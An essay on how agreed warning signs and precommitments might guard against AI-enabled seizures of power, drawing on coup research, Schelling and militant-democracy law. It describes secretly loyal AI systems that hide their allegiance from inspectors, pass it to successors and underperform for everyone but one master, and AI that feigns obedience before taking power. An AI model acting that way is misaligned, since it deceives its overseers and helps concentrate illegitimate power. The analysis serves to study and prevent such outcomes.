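# Tripwires and Precommitments Against Irreversible AI-Enabled Seizures of Power

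## What is an AI-enabled seizure of power, and why might it be irreversible?

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group, or even one person, using advanced artificial intelligence to do work for which earlier plotters needed many people. The danger comes from the people directing obedient AI systems, unlike the older worry that AI might itself escape human control. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, the companies or agencies building the most capable systems. They also think such a coup could happen in an established democracy.

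One proposed defence is to agree on warning signs in advance. Legislators, courts, companies or allied states would name observable events and bind themselves to a response before anyone knows who will cause them. Whether this can work depends on how much warning a seizure would give and whether anyone could undo it afterwards.

### Coups, backsliding and tripwires

In a military coup, soldiers or other members of an elite use or threaten force to remove a government. A coup can take very few people. Sixty troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Davidson and colleagues, who cite both cases, report more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, few of them in mature democracies.

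In an executive coup, or self-coup, a leader who already holds office takes powers that the law does not give them. Peru's elected president, Alberto Fujimori, did this in April 1992, when he dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution with the army's support.

Democratic backsliding is slower. An elected government weakens courts, elections and other checks step by step, often by lawful means. Davidson and colleagues list Venezuela, Hungary and Poland as examples in fairly mature democracies. In Poland, the party that won power in 2015 filled the constitutional court with its own appointees, but it lost its majority in the 2023 election. So backsliding can stop and even reverse. It can also end in an executive coup, once so few checks remain that nobody can enforce them.

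A tripwire is an observable condition, named in advance, that should trigger an agreed response. A precommitment binds someone now to a later action, so that pressure or temptation at the time cannot easily change it. Suppose a legislature decided today that funding for armed drones would lapse automatically if auditors found that one official could command most of them alone. The auditors' finding would be the tripwire, and the automatic lapse would be the precommitment. This helps only if the tripwire is triggered before the point of no return, after which opponents of a seizure can no longer reverse it.

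### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs people to carry rifles, issue permits and run power stations, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than do it. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations helped turn the dismissal into a public scandal. Coup plotters also need other people to cooperate, and a coup is partly a coordination problem in which each officer tries to guess what the others will do.

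This dependence helps keep power spread out, though unevenly. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But more than two billion live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent of it.

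Advanced AI could remove this dependence by doing the work itself. Davidson and colleagues have in mind systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and cyber offence, well beyond anything that existed when they wrote in April 2025. To estimate how large such a workforce might be, they use a projection by the research group Epoch that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10^23 operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. If an AI system could match an expert while using no more computation than a brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion AI workers. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times the roughly 1,800 that an American employee works. By comparison, the equivalent of about 20 million people work full-time in research and development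 worldwide.

The estimates span four orders of magnitude, and all assume brain-like efficiency. Physical work adds further uncertainty, because robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task. But the argument does not depend on the high figures, because even a few million tireless workers who answer to one office would let that office do without much of the cooperation it now has to win.

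Governments also depend on their citizens for money. Those funded by oil or minerals often become less accountable than those funded by their citizens' taxes, a pattern political scientists call the resource curse. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies could likewise become less accountable, since its leaders would lose an economic reason to keep the population prosperous.

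### The three risk factors

Singular loyalty is an AI system's obedience to one person or small group above the law and all other duties. Developers could train this loyalty into a machine, whereas a general has to earn the loyalty of human troops and can lose it. Davidson and colleagues do not expect singular loyalty by default, because they foresee pressure for systems that follow the law and established rules, especially in government and the armed forces. They worry, however, that exceptions might creep in. In one of their examples, a country in a tense rivalry buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict.

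That gap is hard to close even for people acting in good faith. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities disagree about what is legal. An AI system may also have less information than a human officer about the events around it, so a leader could give it a false account of them. And a system that refuses every doubtful order would be of little use for ordinary work.

Secret loyalty is a singular loyalty hidden from the people who use or inspect the system. Unlike a system with a planted trigger, which misbehaves only on a few rare inputs, a secretly loyal system would pursue its master's interests even in situations nobody had scripted, while appearing to serve the institution that deployed it. Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that building this into a prominent AI system unnoticed would be very difficult, because it would take a great deal of technical work by many people. But if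 obedient AI systems did that work instead, a chief executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation would build the one after it. The loyalty could then reach government and military systems years after the chief executive's original order, with no further orders needed.

It is unclear whether inspectors could find it. They could test a system on a wide range of inputs, study its internal activity, or search its training data for signs of tampering. Davidson and colleagues concede that detection may keep pace, but they worry that outside auditors may have weaker AI tools than the company they audit and may lack access to the model's internals or training data.

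Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. It could arise if few projects remain at the frontier. Training costs are climbing, a government may merge the leading projects for security reasons, and a project that automates its own research may pull ahead of the rest. Exclusive access could also arise within a project. Safety rules will probably keep the most dangerous capabilities from the public and most employees, but a chief executive or a head of state may be able to demand access anyway. Once AI does the research, fewer employees will need access.

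The evidence on the number of projects is mixed. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the number of groups training near-frontier models grew from four between 2000 and 2020 to more than twenty afterwards, and that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. In June 2026, Cotra noted in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stayed within a few months of one another. But a lead of a few months may become much more significant. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, software improvements alone would deliver three years of progress at recent rates. If that happened, a rival four months behind would trail by roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

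Each factor makes the others easier to achieve. Openly obedient research systems can build secretly loyal ones. A leader with sole use of a superhuman adviser can ask it how to win approval for obedient weapons, and whether those weapons would obey him in a coup. Secretly loyal systems can underperform for everyone except their master, which gives him exclusive access to their full capabilities even where others seem to have the same tools.

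### From first step to seizure

Davidson and colleagues illustrate the combination with a short fictional scenario. It lays out the order of events, which matters a good deal when placing a tripwire, but it is not evidence of how likely a coup is.

In a hypothetical scenario set in 2030, the US government gathers frontier AI development and computing power into a single agency, Project Prometheus, and gives its leader, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. At this stage, Congress could easily prevent a seizure of power by dividing that authority among several people or declining to create a single project. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks.

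Reeves's project builds a system that can improve itself, and he gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. None of this has to be illegal, and a manager could defend it as efficiency. But it is visible, because the researchers who leave know which checks they used to perform. A legislature that had asked for regular reports on who can direct the project's AI systems would also see the list shrinking towards Reeves alone.

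As superintelligence approaches, Reeves begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, proposes that he make all future systems secretly loyal to him. He gives the order, and each generation passes the loyalty to its successor. No human witness remains, so only technical safeguards installed earlier could stop him. Davidson and colleagues recommend AI research systems that refuse to insert secret loyalties, and security measures that hold against a project's own senior executives as well as outsiders.

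Security testing does not find the hidden loyalty, because Prometheus is too far ahead of the other organisations that might have helped look for it. A second laboratory of similar strength could have detected it, and a rule that the armed forces buy their AI from several independent suppliers could have limited it to part of the arsenal. Without either safeguard, the military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that are all loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state, and the generals cannot override the robots.

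Only the last of these steps looks like a coup. The point of no return comes at deployment, when the public record would show only a successful procurement. Reeves does not set out to take over the country, and an inquiry into his intentions during the first year might well clear him. Davidson and colleagues think that in the most plausible cases, the person starts by seeking far more moderate power. Because the motive may not exist yet, a tripwire for such a case would have to depend on arrangements that outsiders can check, such as who can command a system and who can inspect it.

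### What would make the result permanent

Governments that take power in coups can fall because allies defect, workers strike, the ruler dies, or a neighbouring state intervenes. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could weaken all of these checks.

Most directly, AI could reduce a regime's need for human cooperation. Strikes and civil disobedience work because a regime needs the people who take part in them. If AI systems can do those people's jobs, the regime can wait out the protest or ignore it. A coup leader might also begin with human supporters and later replace them all with AI, even their closest allies. Nobody inside the regime would then have the power to bargain with the leader, moderate them or betray them.

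Death has limited every dictatorship so far, because heirs bring different aims and contested successions give opponents an opening. Software does not age, however, and the people who run it can store exact copies. In 2023 Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued that sufficiently general AI would make it technologically feasible to preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely, by building systems to uphold them. The result is usually called lock-in, meaning that rulers, institutions or values are secure against change for a very long time. After a ruler died, AI systems could keep governing according to the ruler's goals.

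Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that foreign states are a real remaining check. If the coup leaders control only one country, other countries could prevent lock-in, although countries might also sign non-interference treaties that are themselves locked in. The case for permanence is therefore much stronger for a coup in the country that leads in AI. That country might stop others from developing powerful AI, build weapons that shift the military balance at least as much as nuclear weapons did, or grow faster than the rest of the world for long enough to dominate it. Any of these could extend the coup leaders' control far beyond one state.

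All of this assumes that the AI systems do what the ruler wants. If they only pretend to, Davidson and colleagues expect that the coup might succeed until the systems took power for themselves. Their takeover would not return power to anyone else.

### Loss of influence that nobody plans

People could also lose control of their institutions without any plot. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches this conclusion from the same premise, that institutions serve people largely because they need them. Voting and consumer choice give people explicit control over states and markets. People also have implicit control, because economies, states and cultures cannot function without human participation. As AI becomes the more competitive choice for labour, decisions, art and even companionship, both kinds of control weaken, and competition displaces the managers and officials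 who resist the change.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice they are losing their place in the economy, they may not be able to protect it through politics, because the pressures spill over from one domain to another. Companies that profit from replacing workers will spend some of the profit on influencing law and public opinion, and the friendlier rules will bring them more profit to spend. They argue that this could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, even if nobody coordinates to seek power.

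Tripwires are harder to apply to a gradual loss of influence than to a coup. A coup happens on a particular date, and a court or legislature could restrain the people preparing it. When influence is lost gradually, there is no such date, and each step may be a sensible purchase by a firm or a ministry. One could still set a threshold, say on the share of public revenue that comes from AI companies, but it would be somewhat arbitrary, and there would be no culprit to restrain when it was crossed.

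The two pictures also overlap. In one scenario from Hadshar's interview with 80,000 Hours, elections continue and voters, who are getting rich, choose whichever candidate offers the most generous handouts. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. The oligarchs make the political decisions that matter, even though they didn't seize power on any particular day.

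### How likely, and by which route

Numbers for these outcomes are scarce and soft. In a post of 26 November 2026, which links to Forethought's newsletter, nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, put at about 23 per cent the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The author, who goes by that pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, breaks the figure down by route:

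| Route | Estimate by nonplus |
|---|---|
| All routes together | About 23% |
| Routes that involve a head of government | More than half of the total |
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI | One of the two largest routes |
| A democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company | One of the two largest routes |
| Routes that involve only an AI company leader | About 8% |

The figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers have solved the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. If there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, this source adds only 11 or 12 percentage points to the overall risk, and worlds in which alignment fails have to be considered separately. nonplus describes the ranges as wide and the method as a mix of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.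 The total therefore deserves less attention than the ranking and the reason behind it. Company leaders score low mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

This check may not hold. Cotra expects that armed forces will eventually depend wholly on AI to protect them from one another's AI-run forces, and that the leading company could gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI speeds up its own development. A government in that position might see the danger and still need the company. Any scheme of tripwires also faces the difficulty that governments are the natural enforcers of an agreed response, yet most of the estimated risk in nonplus's ranking involves heads of government. In the autocratic route, the people who seize control may never have joined the agreement.

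Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks that such stories badly underrate how hard it is to take military power. As an army company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could disable virtually none of it, even if the swarm controlled the whole internet and the power grid. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and its equipment is generally offline, physically secured and operated by human crews. The military also changes slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler grants that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but he argues that a takeover would have to overcome many of them, and that the small chances of overcoming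 each one multiply.

He is writing about rogue AI that acts against everyone, so his argument needs some adapting before it applies to human plotters. His point about the slow turnover of equipment applies well to them. Reeves could not have surrounded the White House with robots that the army had not yet bought, and a plotter could not hack most of today's arsenal. If automation takes decades, outsiders have decades to notice who controls it. Building factories and weapons in secret is also as hard for human plotters as for a rogue AI.

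Other parts of the argument are weaker when a human is the one seizing power. Steckler asks why an AI system would want to take over and why people would be careless enough to let it, but human ambition needs no special explanation, and a head of state who pushes for obedient weapons is not being careless. A president doesn't need to break into a guarded depot that is already under presidential command. Multiplying the odds of each step also gives a different result when one advantage helps at every step. Five independent steps with even odds all succeed about 3 per cent of the time, but if a superhuman adviser raised the odds of each to 80 per cent, all five would succeed about 33 per cent of the time.

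Some routes to power hardly involve weapons. In another scenario by Davidson and colleagues, a head of state takes sole control of the best AI systems and uses them to win landslide elections and prosecute opponents selectively. The systems then carry out a cyberattack that appears to come from a foreign country, and he uses it to justify emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, no effective opposition remains. Such a leader would not need to replace the military's weapons, though he would still need soldiers not to intervene.

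## Why agree on a response before the danger appears?

A head of state who gathers power step by step gives his opponents several chances to stop him before he dissolves the legislature. Each time, though, they have a respectable reason to wait. He is popular, the foreign threat he cites looks real, and a constitutional confrontation over one more measure seems out of proportion. Precommitment means deciding how to respond before those reasons exist. The arguments for it come from sources including Greek myth, Cold War strategy and game theory, and they do not all support the same kind of rule.

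### Weakness of will and pressure

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The social theorist Jon Elster took this story as his model of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). According to the philosopher Bruno Verbeek, Elster defines committing oneself as acting now in a way that reduces one's later options.

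People who commit themselves in advance often need others to enforce the commitment. Seneca wrote of drinkers who tell their servants beforehand to take them away from the party. Spinoza thought that kings follow the example of Ulysses, who told his crew to keep him tied to the mast whatever he later ordered, when they instruct their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks established law.

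A legislature that would refuse today to let one official command most of the country's armed drones might agree during a war scare if the official promised to give the authority back afterwards. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, describes the usual constitutional version of this argument, that a country may want to commit itself to respecting civil liberties in wartime because panic or short-sightedness could lead it to decisions it would later regret.

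In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Ulysses at the mast sounds as sincere as he did when he gave the original order, and he has since heard something new. Governments face the same difficulty because later leaders sometimes do know better, and a war may actually have started.

One solution is to specify in advance which later orders will be invalid. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, cites a 1949 Norwegian directive under which officers were to mobilise if an enemy attacked, whether or not the government told them to, and to assume that any order to stop was false. Switzerland gave its soldiers a similar instruction in April 1940. A commitment about AI could state that officials should treat any order to switch off the auditing of military systems as invalid, whoever signs it. Schelling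 warns that such arrangements can be quite dangerous. An officer who ignores forged orders to stop fighting will also ignore genuine ones, so the list of invalid orders should be short.

### Deterrence and tripwires

Committing yourself to a response can also change what someone else does. In the 1960s the United States kept about 7,000 troops in West Berlin, a city surrounded by East German territory. They could not have held off the Soviet army, but as Schelling bluntly put it, they could die, and in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not stop there. Soviet leaders knew that no American president could ignore the soldiers' deaths.

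Strategists called such a force a trip wire. It leaves the last decision to the opponent. Schelling borrows the idea of the "last clear chance" from accident law to argue that when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that has left only the other able to prevent it. Slack, in a doctoral dissertation, extends the theory to conventional war, arguing that even a small deployment can, at a relatively low initial cost, make it hard for the defending state to back down because of nationalism.

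An auditor's finding can work much like a military tripwire, except that nobody has to die. Would-be rulers know the response before they act and have to decide whether to trigger it.

Schelling distinguishes deterrence from compellence, his term for making someone do something. You deter by setting up a threat and waiting, but to compel, you have to start something unpleasant and continue until the other side gives way, which requires setting a deadline and deciding how far they must retreat. Telling an official not to take sole command of an arsenal is deterrence, while making the official give it back is compellence against someone who already controls the arsenal. This is a strong reason to attach the response to an early step in a seizure of power.

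Deterrence may even work on people who have no plan to seize power. Davidson and colleagues suggest that leaders might consider it only once they see a clear opportunity, which safeguards could prevent. Dr Reeves, the fictional project leader who had no such ambition at the start, is an example.

### Salami tactics

An opponent who cannot safely challenge a commitment can try to weaken it in small steps, a method known as salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the phrase back to at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed he had beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever-larger parts of their own party, like slices of salami. Schelling is sure that a child invented the method. A child told not to go in the water will sit on the bank with his feet in it, then stand up, with no more of him in the water than before. Then he wades a little,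 and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

Governments probe by sending a patrol across a border, then calling it a mistake if anyone objects and treating it as a precedent if nobody does. Because each step is only slightly larger than the last, the other side never faces a challenge dramatic enough to fight over. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2006) describes a common path from democracy to dictatorship in the same terms. An elected ruler bans one opposition figure, buys a media outlet, packs an electoral commission and pads the vote in a few places, and no single step is a clear signal to revolt.

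A limit agreed before a gradual seizure of power begins singles out one of its steps. Suppose a legislature sets the limit at half of the country's armed drones under one office's sole command. The exact figure is arbitrary, since 49 per cent is hardly safer than 51. But everyone knows they agreed to object at that point, so the step that crosses it stands out from the others.

The rule should also count the total. If an office acquires drones in batches of 3 per cent, an auditor who judges each batch separately may approve every one, even though the seventeenth brings the total to 51 per cent.

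### Expecting others to resist

Even when everyone can see what a ruler is doing, they may all wait for someone else to act. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats policing rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. As Fearon explains the model, the ruler can violate the rights of either of two groups. Challenging the ruler hurts those who do it, and succeeds only if both groups join in. The group that has lost nothing is tempted to stay out, especially if the ruler shares the proceeds with it. But then it can expect no help when the ruler violates its own rights. The two groups can therefore sustain a pact in which each defends the other, but they can also get stuck with neither doing so, since neither gains by protesting alone.

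Some simple arithmetic shows how much expectations matter. Suppose an army officer is deciding whether to refuse an unlawful order. Compared with staying out of it, refusing is worth +3 if enough others refuse as well and −5 if they do not. If *p* is the chance that enough others join, the expected value of refusing is

3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 5

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than 5/8, or 62.5 per cent.

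| Chance that enough others join | Expected value of refusing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.0 | Stay out |
| 62.5% | 0 | Either |
| 80% | +1.4 | Refuse |

If every officer puts the chance that enough others will refuse at 50 per cent, nobody refuses, even if all of them detest the order. Suppose instead that the order crosses a line that parliament, the courts and the army publicly agreed on years earlier, and that this raises everyone's estimate to 80 per cent. Every officer now refuses, though they are no braver and value the outcomes exactly as before. Both expectations also tend to be self-fulfilling, because officers refuse only when they think enough others will.

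The threshold depends on what happens to people who resist alone. If AI surveillance tripled the penalty for failed resistance to −15, the officer would need a chance of success above 15/18, or about 83 per cent, so an expectation of 80 per cent would no longer be enough. If robots could do all of the officers' work, even a refusal by every officer might fail, and *p* would be close to zero whatever anyone had agreed. The line therefore has to trigger the agreed response while refusal can still work.

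The jump from 50 to 80 per cent is an assumption, and it would not happen if nobody knew about the rule. Fearon's model helps to show what might produce it. A ruler receives revenue *v* in each period and decides how much to hand over to the citizens, who can remove the ruler if enough of them protest. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the ruler gives to the next period relative to this one. A ruler who hands over *X* in every period keeps *v* − *X* each time, which is worth (*v* − *X*)/(1 − *δ*) in total. A ruler who keeps everything gets *v* once and then loses office. The ruler therefore does at least as well by handing over *X* as long as *X* is no more than *δv*. With *δ* at 0.9, the threat of revolt could make the ruler hand over as much as 90 per cent of the revenue.

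This works if all citizens can see how the ruler treats everyone. If each citizen sees only their own treatment, and small protests go unnoticed, the threat no longer restrains the ruler. In that version of the model, citizens receive nothing in any equilibrium (stable pattern of behaviour) without protests. Elections solve this problem because everyone can see whether one took place on the appointed day. The published version, *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2011), retains the point that an electoral calendar with known rules gives citizens a public signal for coordinating a rebellion if the ruler suspends or blatantly rigs the vote.

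A tripwire for AI could be a missed deadline. If the law required an independent audit of military AI systems to be published every March, people who could not understand the audit would still notice in April if it was missing. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) reaches a related conclusion about law in general. When ordinary people punish violations, for instance by withdrawing cooperation, they need a shared standard of what deserves punishment, and it has to be stable, open, universal and clear.

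Some evidence from elections suggests that public monitoring helps. Fearon credits reports by domestic and foreign monitors with prompting the mass protests in Ukraine in the winter of 2004–05. He also cites Hyde's study of Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which observers were assigned to polling stations almost at random. In the first round, the incumbent's result was on average almost 6 per cent lower at the stations with observers, which suggests that people cheat less when they are being watched.

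### What coups show about expectations

Coups are a harder test, because the people involved have weapons and very little time. In *Seizing Power*, Singh draws on a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that officers in a coup try to join whichever side they expect the other officers to join, which makes a coup different from both a battle and an election. This is why plotters rush to the radio station, where their best move is to announce that they have already won. Ghanaian officers told Singh that their own politics had little to do with the side they took.

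The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is the most striking case in the book Orbach (2017) reviews in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were decrepit and that their troops were deserting them. The plotters came to believe that their soldiers would not obey and called off the attack on parliament.

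Orbach thinks that Singh takes the theory too far. Seven of the book's eight case studies come from Ghana, and the dataset leaves out the coups of the 1920s and 1930s. In Japan in February 1936, junior officers seized much of central Tokyo and at first seemed to be gaining support, but the coup collapsed after the emperor ordered the army to put them down. Orbach takes this as evidence that ideology and civilian authority matter more than Singh allows. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, adds that a Ghanaian attempt in 1967 failed because mid-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. Loyalty seems to explain that failure better than messaging does.

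The Japanese case is less of a problem for the coordination argument than for Singh's claims about ideology. Officers who revered the emperor knew that their colleagues did too, so each could tell from his order what the rest would do. Something similar may have happened in Turkey in 2016. The rebels took over a major television station, but the president reached the public through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the main opposition parties denounced the coup. These parties disliked the president, but they agreed that a coup was unacceptable. Shared beliefs like these take a long time to form, and a clause in a new AI statute would start with far less authority.

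### Not knowing who will be in a position to seize power

Davidson and colleagues argue that people who already hold great power should want strict safeguards too, if they think about the question behind a "veil of ignorance", as though they did not know who would get the chance to seize control. The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their place in society.

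Suppose five rivals have equal chances of ending up with sole control of the most capable AI systems. Without limits, each has a 20 per cent chance of ruling and an 80 per cent chance of living under one of the others. Refusing limits makes sense only for a rival who values ruling more than four times as much as they fear being ruled. If one rival's chance rises to 60 per cent, refusing makes sense for that rival if they value ruling more than two-thirds as much as they fear being ruled. The rivals therefore need to agree on limits before it becomes clear who is ahead, because the front-runner will then have less reason to accept them.

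Leading AI companies and elected presidents both have reason to worry about what someone else could do with the same powers. The companies have stayed within months of one another, and a president will have a successor, quite possibly from the other party. Uncertainty about who will hold power is already limited, though, since everyone knows who the heads of government are and which few companies lead. Davidson and colleagues hope that a broad consensus formed now would let powerful people keep one another in check.

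*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) argues that rulers have a selfish reason to accept limits. A leader competing for power needs supporters, and they worry that he won't reward them once he has won. He can recruit more of them if he accepts a court that could remove him. If AI systems can do the supporters' work, he has much less to gain from this bargain, so it is easiest to get leaders to agree to limits while they still have to recruit people.

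### Rules that bind other people

Elster came to doubt that constitutions work like the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits his change of mind to the historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster considers this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He points out that Ulysses also constrained his rowers, by putting wax in their ears.

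A governing party could easily do the same with AI by writing tripwires that restrict private companies, or the opposition's allies, but not the president's systems. The weakness-of-will argument would not support such a rule, because the party would not be restraining itself.

The other arguments are stronger, because a rule can deter a future president who had no part in writing it, and citizens can coordinate around a line that somebody else drew. But these arguments require a rule that applies to everyone, including its authors while they are still in office. A rough test is whether the governing party would vote for the same text if it expected to lose the next election.

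Agreeing on a response in advance leaves open the question of who will enforce the agreement. Thomas Hobbes thought that a sovereign who is bound only to himself is not bound, because he can repeal any law that troubles him. James Madison feared that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers". In 1788 he predicted that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government, no written prohibition would stop them from suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. Levinson observes that sending the dispute to judges does not settle it, because we still have to explain why people with guns obey the judges.

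Levinson finds the beginnings of an answer in Madison's approach of giving power to people whose interests lie in upholding the rule. This works only if their interests stay aligned with the rule and the arrangement that gives them power is hard to overturn. For an AI tripwire, that might mean letting opposition legislators appoint some of the auditors and protecting the auditors' budget from the executive. A powerful leader can still bribe or threaten the enforcers, a problem Bandeira (2024) studies in a formal model of constitutional limits.

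### Threats that nobody believes

Suppose a government warns that it will shut down the country's leading AI company if the chief executive takes sole control of the company's systems. A foreign rival is only a few months behind, so carrying out the threat would hurt the government badly, and the chief executive may reasonably expect it to find an excuse not to. Schelling saw the same weakness in threats of all-out nuclear war, because the Soviet Union might expect the United States to reconsider and offer what his children called "one more chance".

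His main remedy is to put yourself in a position where you have to respond, or where failing to respond would do you serious harm. A legislature can approximate this by making the response the default, as with drone funding that lapses automatically. Nobody then needs the courage to cut off the money, and the president's supporters would have to win a public, recorded vote to restore it. They might well win, but the vote would alert everyone else, much as a cancelled election would.

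Smaller threats are also easier to believe. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. Instead of trying to remove them, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. Schelling reports that this worked. The equivalent threat against an AI company might be a pause in new government contracts, which a government could carry out without much harm to itself and later reverse.

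Schelling adds that commitments lose value if a country makes too many. This is an argument against long lists of tripwires, because a busy legislature would ignore most breaches.

A leader may also dismantle the response before it is triggered. Davidson and colleagues concede that this is a real risk, but reply that no one can unilaterally remove some safeguards, such as government oversight or terms of service that a developer enforces technically, and that others will be harder to remove if they work efficiently and people understand the case for them. The way AI companies and allied governments have behaved when it was time to keep such promises is better evidence than any of this theory.

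### Conduct just short of the line

A precise limit also shows people how far they can go. When East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, the West was firmly committed to defending West Berlin but only vaguely committed to the city as a whole. The Western governments interpreted the vague commitment leniently and let the wall stand. Schelling thinks the Soviets probably expected this. In the drone example, an ambitious official would stop at 49 per cent and look for other kinds of power that the rule does not cover.

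If the limit is far enough from the point of no return, someone who stops just short of it has done little harm, and the rule has worked. The problem is setting the limit at the last safe moment, which legislators may want to do to avoid false alarms. Where they can set it depends partly on how sure they need to be before acting.

Schelling writes that where reliable trip wires are not available, an occasional booby trap placed at random may serve some of the same purpose. Such unpredictability is in tension with the coordination argument, which needs a standard clear enough for everyone to recognise a violation. A legislature could get some of the benefits of both by publishing exactly what counts as a violation while keeping the timing and targets of its inspections secret. The official at 49 per cent would then know the limit, but not when the auditors would come or whether they would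 check drones on order as well as those already delivered.

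## When have courts let democracies act against a threat before it takes power?

An official who stops just short of a limit, with 49 per cent of a country's drones, has broken no rule, even if everyone can guess what he wants next. Democracies have faced a similar problem for about a century, because a party that intends to abolish elections can campaign lawfully until it wins power. German courts and the European Court of Human Rights have had to decide how much danger a state must show before it may ban such a party, and their answers have changed over time.

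### Tolerance and militant democracy

Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that a society that tolerates everyone, including people who want to destroy tolerance, may end up with no tolerance. He called this the paradox of tolerance. He thought it unwise to suppress intolerant ideas while argument could answer them and public opinion could keep them in check. But he claimed the right to suppress them, by force if necessary, when their followers refused to argue and used fists or pistols instead. People often quote the paradox as a broader licence to silence extremists.

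Eight years earlier Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist in exile in the United States, had argued for militant democracy, the doctrine that a democracy may restrict people who would use its freedoms to abolish it. He saw little use in arguing with fascism because he saw it mainly as a technique for winning power by exploiting free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament. He surveyed the laws European democracies were already using to defend themselves, including bans on party militias and on political uniforms, which Britain had outlawed in 1936.

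The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen had taken the opposite view in 1932, as the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, was failing. He wrote that a democracy that uses force to survive against the majority's will has already stopped being one. This objection is hard to answer once a majority wants to end democracy, but it has less force against action taken before then, and the Nazis never won a majority in a free election.

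The Nazi party's rise shows why it is so difficult to time a ban. The party took 2.6 per cent of the vote in May 1928, 18.3 per cent in September 1930 and 37.3 per cent in July 1932. In 1928 the state could have banned it easily, but a reasonable judge might have thought it too small to bother with. By 1932 it was clearly dangerous, but it was also the largest party in parliament and had hundreds of thousands of stormtroopers.

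German authorities had the legal power to act early against the Nazi Party, but they had no commitment to keep using it. They banned the party after its failed putsch of 1923, then let it re-form in 1925. They banned its stormtroopers in April 1932, but a new government lifted the ban two months later.

### The Communist Party, 1956

West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, allows the Federal Constitutional Court to ban a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order". Only the federal government or either chamber of parliament, the Bundestag or the Bundesrat, can apply for a ban. According to Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026), the court has banned only two parties in 75 years. They were the Socialist Reich Party, a successor to the Nazis, in 1952, and the Communist Party of Germany (KPD) in 1956.

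The government applied for the KPD ban in 1951, and the judges took almost five years to decide. By then the party had already lost most of its voters. Its share of the vote fell from 5.7 per cent in 1949 to 2.2 per cent in 1953, when it lost all its seats in the Bundestag.

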